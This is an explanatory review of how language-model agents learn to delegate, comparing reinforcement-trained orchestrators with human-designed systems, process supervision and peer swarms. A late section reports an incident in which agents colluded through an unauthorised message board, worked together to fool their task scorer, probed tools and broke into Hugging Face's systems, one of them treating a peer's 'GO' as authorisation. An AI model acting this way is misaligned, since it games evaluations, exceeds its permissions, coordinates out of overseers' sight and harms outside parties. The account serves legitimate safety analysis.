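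Orchestrators did little to question their subagents' answers. The plainest example is Pi, which accepted 67 labels for 188 questions. In the RLM's long trivia run, the orchestrator did notice that six labels came back as "country", which wasn't a permitted category. It tested its labelling instructions on a few made-up questions and then counted the six as "location", but it never rechecked any of the real labels. The answer was safe anyway, because the two totals it had to compare, 1,442 and 568, were far apart.

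The folding agent's research run is a counterexample, because the agent tested its first candidate and then kept looking. It could search for evidence itself, while the lead agent in WideSeek-R1 can check a report only by starting another subagent. So when agents don't question reports, it may be partly because their harness makes checking harder. The reward may also play a part, since it usually gives a correct answer full credit whether or not any agent checked it.

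### How much did the developers build in?

Whether these strategies "emerged" depends partly on how many others the model could have tried. The developers ruled out or discouraged many alternatives.

| System | Levels of subagents in training | Other influences on its calls |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | A bonus for starting subagents, a limit on critical steps, and tasks suited to parallel work |
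| Context folding | 1 | At most ten branches, opened one at a time in the main version, and a penalty for a long main thread |
| WideSeek-R1 | 1 | A lead agent with no other tool, and many training tasks that ask for tables |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Up to 6 in the crafting game and 2 for transcripts | A prompt that recommended delegation in the game, and a bonus for successful subtasks on transcripts |
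| RLM, 2026 study | 1 | A prompt to orchestrate instead of solving, with suggested batch sizes |

The evidence that training led a model to discover parallel work is weakest for WideSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues built its synthetic training questions around tables with a target of 10 to 50 rows. The lead agent has to delegate and then wait for every subagent in the group to finish, so it can't adjust the plan when the first report arrives. Training can improve how it divides the rows and writes the instructions, but the developers chose the overall pattern.

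Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could have worked alone, so it has a better claim to have learned to start subagents.

The strategies most likely to be learned are those that went beyond or against the developers' settings. On 50-question tasks, the folding agent used about three times as many branches as training had allowed, though still fewer than one per question. The crafting agents went four levels deeper than training had allowed. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost stopped making subcalls on LongReason despite training instructions to orchestrate. The RLM's batching programs were plausibly learned too, because most of the gains on longer inputs didn't depend on the detailed advice in the prompt.

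### New strategies or stronger old ones?

A model may also have used a strategy before training, but only rarely. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning produces strategies the model did not already have. Some argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already have reached with enough attempts, while others argue that long training can lead to solutions the model could not have reached before.

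Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this in an artificial language where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to apply single rewriting rules. A rule might replace "ae" with "c", or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to train the model to reduce a long string to one target symbol. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

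The model had a limit of 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it had to combine rules. With the two rules above, for example, it could turn "bae" directly into "a". The original training had contained no such combined steps.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none in the two hardest groups. After training, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model first got better at applying single rules. Valid combined steps became more common from around update 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about update 12,500. Steps that applied several independent rules at once appeared later.

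The researchers also trained a version to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by the way GRPO compares successes with failures. Suppose *n* of *G* attempts succeed, and some feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. The push that GRPO gives to that feature is proportional to

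*k*⁺ / *n* − *k*⁻ / (*G* − *n*),

which is the feature's share of the successes minus its share of the failures. The same calculation applies to a subcall. If a wasteful subcall appears in three of four successes and all four failures, the result is 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, and GRPO makes it less likely. Imitating the successes would teach the model to make that subcall, because three-quarters of the examples contain it.

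The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the model trained with GRPO found valid combined steps that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It could use these steps with new variables, and it applied a pattern that training had never required.

None of these experiments involves delegation, so they support only an analogy. The token limit in the artificial language resembles Moonshot's limit on critical steps, since both make the obvious step-by-step method fail, which encourages the model to find another. When the researchers varied the original training, they found that new strategies also depended on whether the model had already learned to chain simple steps together.

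Models that learn to delegate usually do so fairly often before training. Zhang and colleagues' two models already made subcalls in 43% to 50% of their runs before reinforcement learning, so training had many examples of delegation to reinforce. Researchers could test whether the batching program was new by giving the original model the trivia task 1,024 times and looking for the same program in its attempts. If it appeared even a few times, training had made an existing strategy reliable.

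## How do learned strategies differ from decompositions designed by people?

People can also divide a task themselves, by writing fixed code or by giving advice in a prompt. Three well-documented designs, from 2021, 2025 and 2026, leave progressively more of the division to the model.

### A fixed tree for summarising books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the team wrote a program that cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries and has the model summarise the result, repeating this until one summary is left. An average book has about 200 passages, and the tree of summaries usually has four levels. Each call also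 includes earlier summaries from the same level, which give the model the story so far.

The model controls neither the number of calls nor where the book is cut. The length of the book determines the number of calls, and the program cuts at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can, with some randomness. Nobody chose these boundaries for their meaning, yet different random cuts produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

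The project used reinforcement learning only to teach summarising. Labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries the model had written. The team trained a reward model to predict which summary labellers would prefer, then trained the summariser to score well on it. Each call was a separate training episode, and no reward passed from one call to another. This made human feedback practical, because labellers did not have to read a whole book, which took more than 12 hours, and then spend another hour summarising it.

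On 40 popular books from 2020, labellers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 and just over 15% a 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than any of the individual steps, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Some errors came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the passage alone doesn't make that clear, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The first level of summaries would probably also leave out a detail that looks trivial in an early chapter but later identifies the murderer. Wu and colleagues thought a learned decomposition might help with some of these problems, though not with themes that build up through many small details.

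### Written advice for a research team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature in Claude. A lead agent plans the work, saves the plan outside its context, and starts subagents that search in parallel. Once they have all reported, the lead agent either starts more subagents or finishes. Another agent then adds the citations.

Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple queries and kept looking for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic corrected this mainly by rewriting the prompts, which now include guidance on how much effort to spend on a query.

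| Kind of query | Suggested effort |
|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 agent, 3 to 10 tool calls |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents, 10 to 15 calls each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities |

The lead agent's messages to subagents also needed rules. When it sent a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits.

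Moonshot and others address the same kinds of failure with reward terms. Anthropic could fix only the failures that somebody noticed, whereas an outcome reward discourages anything that lowers the score, even if nobody has noticed it. But it doesn't correct faults that leave the score unchanged. For example, Anthropic's human testers found that the agents preferred content farms to academic papers that ranked lower in search results. An outcome reward wouldn't discourage that as long as the content farm had the right answer.

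A system in which Claude Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal Anthropic test. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. The test compares two prompted systems, so it provides no evidence about learned delegation.

### Planners and workers

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a swarm that Cursor built for very large programming tasks and tested in July 2026. Planners split a goal into pieces, workers write the code, and no agent does both. The tree of agents can grow as deep as the task requires. Lin suspects that the design works mainly because each agent's context contains only one kind of information, and that running agents in parallel matters less.

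An earlier version of the swarm had serious coordination problems, and Cursor added a fix for each.

| Problem | Cursor's fix |
|---|---|
| Two planners build the same thing in different ways | A prompt rule that no two branches of the tree may settle the same question |
| Planners keep undoing each other's changes | Shared design documents, and an agent that reconciles contradictions |
| Workers overwrite each other's code | A neutral agent that resolves the conflict |
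| Popular files grow until every change collides | Workers flag the file, and another agent splits it up |
| Agents won't change core code | Permission to break it, with a comment explaining why |

Lin attributes agents' reluctance to change core code to habits they learned while working with people on existing software. So even a design written entirely by people may have to work around habits the models learned in training.

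To test the fixes, Cursor had both versions of the swarm rebuild SQLite, a database engine, in Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor ran both versions with the same four combinations of planner and worker models and the same four-hour limit. It scored the results on a suite of millions of queries with known answers. The new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

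The old and new swarms differed most when Grok 4.5 both planned and did the work. The old swarm saved about 68,000 changes in roughly two hours, 70 times the new swarm's rate, and had over 70,000 conflicts between agents before Cursor paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. When Claude Fable 5 planned and Cursor's Composer 2.5 did the work, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

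Both swarms are human designs, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about learned strategies. It shows how much a design can matter when the models stay the same, so a learned system that beats a poor human design may still lose to a good one. Cursor made many changes at once, so it isn't clear which helped most.

Written rules can also fail when the model changes. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model reacted more strongly than the other models to literal and emphasised wording and fell into runaway loops. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead.

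### Who makes each decision?

The table compares the three human designs with three systems trained by reinforcement learning.

| System | Number of calls | Depth | Subtask boundaries | Messages | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summariser | Code | Code | Code | Fixed format | Code |
| Anthropic's research system | Model, with suggested ranges | One level in the published design | Model, with written advice | Model, with required contents | Model |
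| Cursor's swarm | Model | Model | Model, with a rule against overlap | Model, plus shared documents | Not described |
| WideSeek-R1 | Trained model, up to 10 at once | People, one level | Trained model, after two worked examples | Trained model | Trained model, within a turn limit |
| Kimi K2.5 | Trained model, up to 100 subagents | People, one level | Trained model | Trained model | Trained model, within a step limit |
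| RLM, 2026 study | Program written by the trained model | People, one level | The same program | The same program | Trained model, within a turn limit |

The book summariser is the only design in which people make every decision. In the two later designs, the model makes most of the choices that a trained orchestrator makes, but people shape those choices with text instead of a reward. Cursor's planners can choose the depth of delegation more freely than most trained orchestrators, because developers usually limit training to one level to keep it stable.

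Learned systems also receive human advice. The prompt for WideSeek-R1's lead agent includes two worked examples. In one, the task is to list the ten richest people from China and from the United States, with their birth years and universities. Two subagents find the names, and then the lead agent starts one subagent per person, ten at a time. The other example divides a task about Ivy League universities in the same way. Training may have made the model better at dividing tasks row by row, but Xu and colleagues had already shown it the pattern.

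### The closest head-to-head tests

A fair test would compare a learned strategy with a good human-written one, using the same model, tools and budget. Such tests seem to be rare. The papers on WideSeek-R1 and *E³-Orch* come close, but neither meets all these conditions.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the untrained model in the WideSeek-R1 harness in effect follows a human design given in its prompts. Training raised its item-level score on WideSearch by 8.8 points, but the trained system also did far more work.

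| Average per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns by the lead agent | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Subagents started | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Turns by each subagent | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Pages opened | 11.9 | 74.1 |
| Turns in total | 23.2 | 91.0 |

The trained system took almost four times as many turns, so some of its gain may come from extra effort that someone could also have requested in a prompt. Another experiment suggests that effort isn't the whole explanation, because with the number of turns fixed, the untrained system got worse when it went up to ten subagents, while the trained one kept improving. The researchers think that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained lead agent.

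WideSeek-R1 also tested two older hand-built workflows, OWL and MiroFlow, with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. They scored 20.2% and 23.7%, well below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model in the WideSeek-R1 harness. The choice of harness mattered about as much as training, although OWL and MiroFlow were not built for filling in tables.

*E³-Orch* includes more baselines. All use the same subagent models and tools, and those with an orchestrator use the same 7-billion-parameter model for that role. The table shows average scores for three of the untrained baselines and two versions of the trained system. AutoGen is a fixed conversation between two agents. In multi-agent debate, agents criticise each other's answers. MAS-Zero prompts a model to design a team for each task and then improve it.

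| System | Orchestration | Mathematics | Household and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Fixed | 37.0 | 47.2 | 5.5 |
| Multi-agent debate | Fixed | 37.9 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| MAS-Zero | Prompted | 46.5 | 54.0 | 7.3 |
| *E³-Orch* without milestones | Trained | 46.3 | 60.7 | 10.3 |
| *E³-Orch* | Trained | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |

The full system had the highest scores. It also used the fewest tokens of the systems whose token use the developers compared, so a bigger budget doesn't explain its lead. That count leaves out the orchestrator's own tokens. But the full system's training tasks included examples from the same household and shopping environments as the tests, so it had practice that the untrained systems lacked.

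The developers designed the orchestrator to work through one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. When they removed milestones and trained it to plan the whole task at once, its mathematics score fell to about the level of MAS-Zero. Part of the drop may come from worse training, because removing milestones also left fewer points at which training could compare alternatives. Even so, the best learned system in this comparison depends on a structure that people designed.

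The evidence that learned strategies outperform designed ones is stronger for compaction, a simpler skill than delegation. Cassano and Rush reported that Cursor's Composer, after training, wrote shorter and better summaries than a carefully tuned prompt produced. There is no equally direct result for delegation.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who helped manage the book project, had earlier proposed an ideal form of human decomposition called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can send subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. The person then reads the replies and writes an answer. If there are three levels of helpers and everyone above the lowest level asks ten subquestions, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies of the person.

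Nobody could run HCH with real people. It is meant as a standard for training, and iterated amplification is a way to approach it. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested, four processes run side by side:

1. A person answers questions by writing subquestions, which the current model answers, and combining the replies.
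2. A second model learns to predict the person's subquestions and final answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with the first model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly.

At first the model's replies are useless, so it can learn only what the person could answer alone. Once it can answer easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. There is no outside reward, and the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person chooses subquestions and uses the replies.

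*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering a question with access to a model *M*, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). If the imitation ever became perfect, then

*M* = Amp(*M*).

The model would behave like a person consulting models that behave like a person consulting models, and so on without end, which is HCH.

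Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 64 repetitions can be divided by asking where the item is after 32, then where it goes from there after another 32. The method solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program replaced the person in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can divide real problems this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

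The finished model also answers in one step instead of delegating, and the researchers expect that its internal method will generally differ from the decomposition used in training. Orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning still make visible subcalls after training.

### Where imitation and reward choose differently

An HCH-style model would make the subcalls a person would make if they had capable helpers. Outcome training reinforces whichever subcalls raise the final score. The two approaches can conflict when the score imperfectly measures what the person wants.

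The training data for WideSeek-R1 makes it easy to imagine such a case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference answers, and Xu and colleagues discarded questions on which two separate Gemini answers disagreed too much. One question asks for a table of New Zealand's national parks, with details such as area and year of establishment, for research on conservation geography. Suppose that Gemini took one park's area from an encyclopedia whose figure was out of date. The orchestrator could send either of these subtasks:

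- Copy the area from the park's encyclopedia article.
- Find the area in the conservation department's records, and explain any difference from the encyclopedia.

If the first subtask returns the reference figure in 95% of attempts and the second in 40%, outcome training favours the first. The figure is one of 65 cells, so the effect on this table is tiny, but similar choices would come up in thousands of other tables. A person who needed the table for research would probably send the second subtask, so a model trained to imitate that person would send it too.

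A model that imitates a person also learns that person's wasted effort, such as habitual checks that never change the answer. A reward that includes cost can remove such checks, and *E³-Orch* gives an example. The task was to identify the subject of a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, then say which of the churchmen who consecrated him as a bishop never became pope. A baseline orchestrator confirmed the subject twice and looked for the consecration record in two separate sources. It used 11 steps, seven of them on the more expensive subagent. The trained orchestrator looked up each fact once and checked that the record belonged to the right man. It used nine steps, two of them on the more expensive subagent. Both gave the correct answer, Alfonso Visconti.

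The extra lookups were redundant for this question, as the developers say, but researchers also use a second source to find errors in the first. A reward for correct answers that use little compute will preserve this habit only if the extra lookups correct enough errors during training to outweigh the compute they use.

### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, set out a safety argument for human decomposition in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In a process-based system, people understand and directly supervise the steps, whereas an outcome-based system can use any steps that improve the final result. They argue that because a score only approximates what people want, the harder a system optimises it, the more likely the system is to find a method that scores well but that people would reject if they understood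 it. For work such as long-term policy advice, the real outcome may also arrive too late to correct anything. If people instead reward steps that make sense in themselves, the system has less incentive to find methods they would reject.

Christiano and colleagues warn, for example, that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

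The book summariser was trained with process supervision. Labellers judged each summary against the text the model was given, and the success of the whole-book summary did not affect the reward for earlier steps. The model therefore had no incentive to distort a chapter summary to make the final one look better.

Learned delegation is arguably already fairly open to inspection. Orchestrators write their task descriptions in ordinary language, and an RLM writes its plan as a program. Harnesses can log all of this, whereas a model produced by iterated amplification may do the same reasoning internally. But somebody still has to read the logs, and Cursor's swarm saves up to about 1,000 changes per second. Anthropic monitors how its agents make decisions and interact, but for privacy reasons it doesn't monitor the contents of individual conversations. Logs may also fail to reveal a problem to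 the people who read them. An instruction to copy a figure from an encyclopedia looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the reference answers were made.

Another objection is that imitating people limits a system to methods people already use. This objection is strong against pure imitation but weaker against process supervision, because people can often judge work they couldn't easily produce. When Wu and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise single passages, 10,000 human-written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 20,000 human-written summaries. The comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. However, a judge who doesn't recognise a better way to divide a task won't reward it. Judging steps separately can also miss errors that would show up in a final score. For example, a labeller who saw only the passage from *Pride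 and Prejudice* might reasonably have approved the marriage proposal.

Critics can also point out that human designs fail. People wrote every rule in the old Cursor swarm, and it still produced tens of thousands of conflicts. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could alter its subagents' behaviour unpredictably. So understanding each rule is not enough to predict what a system will do. These failures were obvious because they wasted money or produced bad results, but Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument concerns failures that improve the score, which give developers no such warning. The disagreement is therefore about how often outcome training produces strategies that look sensible at every step but, taken as a whole, exploit the score, and benchmark results can't settle that.

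Developers can also combine learned strategies with decompositions designed by people. In *E³-Orch*, milestones restrict the process while a reward trains the choices within it. SERA scores each subagent on criteria that the model wrote in advance.

### How readable is learned delegation?

The most basic requirement is that the harness can read the plan. *E³-Orch* measures this with and without its small reward for well-formed plans.

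| Plans that pass each check | With the reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 100.0% | 74.3% |
| No broken or circular dependencies | 96.3% | 62.1% |
| Every step has a valid subagent | 100.0% | 85.7% |
| The plan runs and produces a result | 95.4% | 60.4% |

Rewards for correct answers and low cost were not enough to keep the plans runnable, even though a plan that can't run is no help in solving the task. Adding a third reward, with a tenth of the weight of the performance reward, largely fixed the problem. Developers can probably train for other kinds of clarity too, as long as a program can check them.

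A subtask's description may not match the work that follows. In Sun and colleagues' context-folding experiments, branches strayed from their stated subtasks slightly more often after training on the outcome alone. A penalty for straying made this much less common, and the descriptions reliably matched the work only with this penalty.

Researchers have much less data on how well people can follow the logs. Wu and colleagues argue that a reader with access to the whole tree can trace a doubtful fact in a book summary back to the original passage, but they don't report how often readers succeed. They found that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so unclear intermediate text makes human supervision less reliable.

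For trained orchestrators, *E³-Orch* prints two pairs of plans, and its developers say they didn't count how often the differences within each pair occur. Neither that paper nor the WideSeek-R1 paper tests whether people can spot a bad subtask by reading the agents' messages, or whether the messages become harder to understand as training continues. Researchers could test both by planting errors in logs from before and after training and counting how many of the errors readers find.

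## What happens when agents are trained to work together as peers?

In most trained systems, subagents report to their orchestrator and can't talk to each other. In a peer swarm, any agent can message any other, and all of them work towards a shared goal. The group has no fixed leader, though some agents may end up leading, but only because others follow them.

| | Orchestrator with subagents | Peer swarm |
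|---|---|---|
| Who holds the whole task | The orchestrator | Any or all of the agents |
| Who divides the work | The orchestrator | The agents, by proposing and accepting pieces |
| Messages | Instructions go down, and one report comes back | In any direction, at any time |

An orchestrator requests the reports it receives, but an agent working with peers can also receive messages it didn't request. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that adds new tasks and messages to a queue for each agent. The agent takes an item, works on it with its tools until it ends its turn, and then returns to the queue. An idle agent starts again when a new item arrives. A run ends when every queue is empty or the time is up. Each agent has to decide whether to trust a message and whether to interrupt its own work to help.

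### Training agents among other agents

An outcome reward can in principle train peers too. Suppose four copies of one model each hold a few numbers and must work together to submit one sorted list. If the reward depends only on the list, messages that pass on the right numbers will appear more often in successful attempts, so training will make such messages more likely.

OpenAI trains some of its models among other agents but has published little about how. Most of its training and evaluation settings keep agents apart, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company turns on "multi-agent" features for some fraction of samples. These features let a model delegate work to subagents, which can then communicate with one another as peers. This account settles whether OpenAI trained its models to coordinate, which Zhang's survey had to leave open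 in May.

Noam Brown, who built poker and Diplomacy programs before joining OpenAI, has been the main person discussing this work in public. Understanding AI, which covered several of his interviews, reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and seemed to tend to work alone, and Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 that messages from peers disrupted their reasoning.

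This sounds a lot like serial collapse, which Moonshot countered in Kimi K2.5 with a temporary bonus for starting subagents. Whether OpenAI did anything similar is unknown. Brown mainly attributed the eventual success to the models becoming more general and powerful. In 2025 he had criticised the field for approaches that needed too much handholding and wouldn't scale, but he gave no example of a better one.

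OpenAI's post doesn't describe the reward, the number of agents in a training group, or the share of samples with the multi-agent features turned on. It also doesn't explain how the company divides credit when a group succeeds or fails, or compare a model before and after multi-agent training.

### How agents organised themselves in July 2026

The most detailed public record of large-scale peer behaviour comes from an incident OpenAI hadn't planned. In July 2026 the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible to solve as intended. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some communicated through an unauthorised message board, and a large group later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

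Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the group worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of these were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

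On the first evening, many of the messages were questions and requests for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. Some had the same task and formed small teams to work on it. Many agents couldn't solve their tasks but still tried to get a passing score, which gave them a common problem even when their tasks differed. Dozens or hundreds of them began working on general ways to fool the scorer, a shared goal that nobody at OpenAI had given them.

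According to OpenAI, some agents then looked for weaknesses, others looked for credentials, and others focused on communication or coordination. Agents offered their expertise in exchange for help and left requests for peers who might be better able to follow a lead.

One agent became an important coordinator about ten hours after the board began. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the board's founder, whose computing budget was running low, handed its accumulated work to this agent, which had more resources. The coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

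Even so, the coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, so most of the delegation came from other agents. A different agent became a leading coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. In a commentary on the incident, Pathways AI calls this kind of group "multi-leader" because it has several high-level decision-makers. Pathways AI argues that agents became leaders almost purely because of the information they had found and shared. It also notes that the swarm contained many ordinary arrangements of one decision-maker with subagents, so peers can evidently build hierarchies of their own.

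The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and avoiding duplicate work. They used labels such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, and marked who owned a piece of work. In one case, agents that read a request to hold waited for the sender to finish. In another, a group ignored requests to pause and kept blocking a queue that others needed.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. The coordinator assigned long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues judge from the records that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. Nobody tested this by running the comparison.

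The agents' willingness to cooperate also led many of them to join an attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and it stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although a peer had no power to authorise anything. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Others refused, and some acted to stop private data from being transferred.

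For these accounts, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do much of the reading, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warn that these agents made errors and may have made the swarm's activity seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### How much of this came from training?

OpenAI had not turned on communication between these agents, and their instructions covered only their own tasks, so the cooperation didn't come from a workflow or prompt written by OpenAI. Once an agent found the board, the messages on it acted as prompts. This helps explain how quickly new agents conformed, but not why the first agents started posting.

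OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. It found rare cases during training in which agents without multi-agent tools collaborated through side channels, and it believes that this began as generalisation from multi-agent training, where models had tools for working together. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators couldn't test this because they had agreed not to look into how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained the research model.

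OpenAI's strongest evidence is a graph showing that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A rise during training is better evidence than a few striking transcripts, but it has two possible explanations. Agents may have carried the habit over from tasks on which OpenAI wanted them to cooperate. Or they may have found the side channels by chance, earned more reward by using them, and so learned to use them again. The second explanation doesn't require multi-agent training, and it is a serious possibility because OpenAI reports that reward reinforced another kind of misconduct in that run, which was probing the limits of tools and systems.

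OpenAI reports that the first message was usually a note an agent had left for itself as external memory. Other agents found the note and began using the same place to talk to each other. Long-running agents normally keep notes, so a message board could start this way without any training in teamwork.

The agents' circumstances also mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents also had very large budgets and rarely gave up. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its system prompt. That test didn't measure teamwork, but it shows how much the setting can change a trained model's behavior.

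Multi-agent training is therefore a plausible cause of the cooperation, and OpenAI is in a good position to know. How much it contributed is still unclear. To find out, researchers would have to give the same impossible tasks to two versions of a model, one trained with other agents and one trained without them, and compare how often each starts to communicate. There is even less evidence that multi-agent training produced the particular roles. The models may have learned the coordinator and recruiter roles from the large amount of training text about how people run projects.

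### Responsibility in teams without team training

Srinivasan and colleagues ran five Claude models, which Anthropic had aligned as individual agents, as teams in a harness under controlled conditions. They did not train any of the teams, so their results show how capable agents cooperate when developers simply put them together.

In their first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and had to choose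 between limiting misinformation and attracting views.

A single agent did each task alone. In the basic team, a manager split the work among eight coders who couldn't message each other, so this team is closer to an orchestrator with subagents than to a peer swarm. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. On the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught.

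| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models. Its team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than its single agent's program did, but on the news task it had the smallest gap between team and single agent. A developer couldn't have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

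Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. A coder who has finished one module may never run the whole program. If it does run the program and sees a harmful result, it may ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else, because the fault lies outside its module. Each coder is following its instructions sensibly, and agents that constantly rewrote each other's work would cause other problems.

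To test this, another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. The figures are averages across the models on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage left after accounting for the behaviours |
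|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but this is a statistical association. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have biased its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

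The group chat is the version closest to a peer swarm, since all nine agents could post to it. It helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety also failed to close the gap.

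Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. This agent could change any file and had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious about its own module. Using both was the most reliable remedy. It brought every model's team back to about the single agent's level on sepsis, and did the same on news for all but Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind. Because the goals conflict, a higher safety score generally meant a lower business score.

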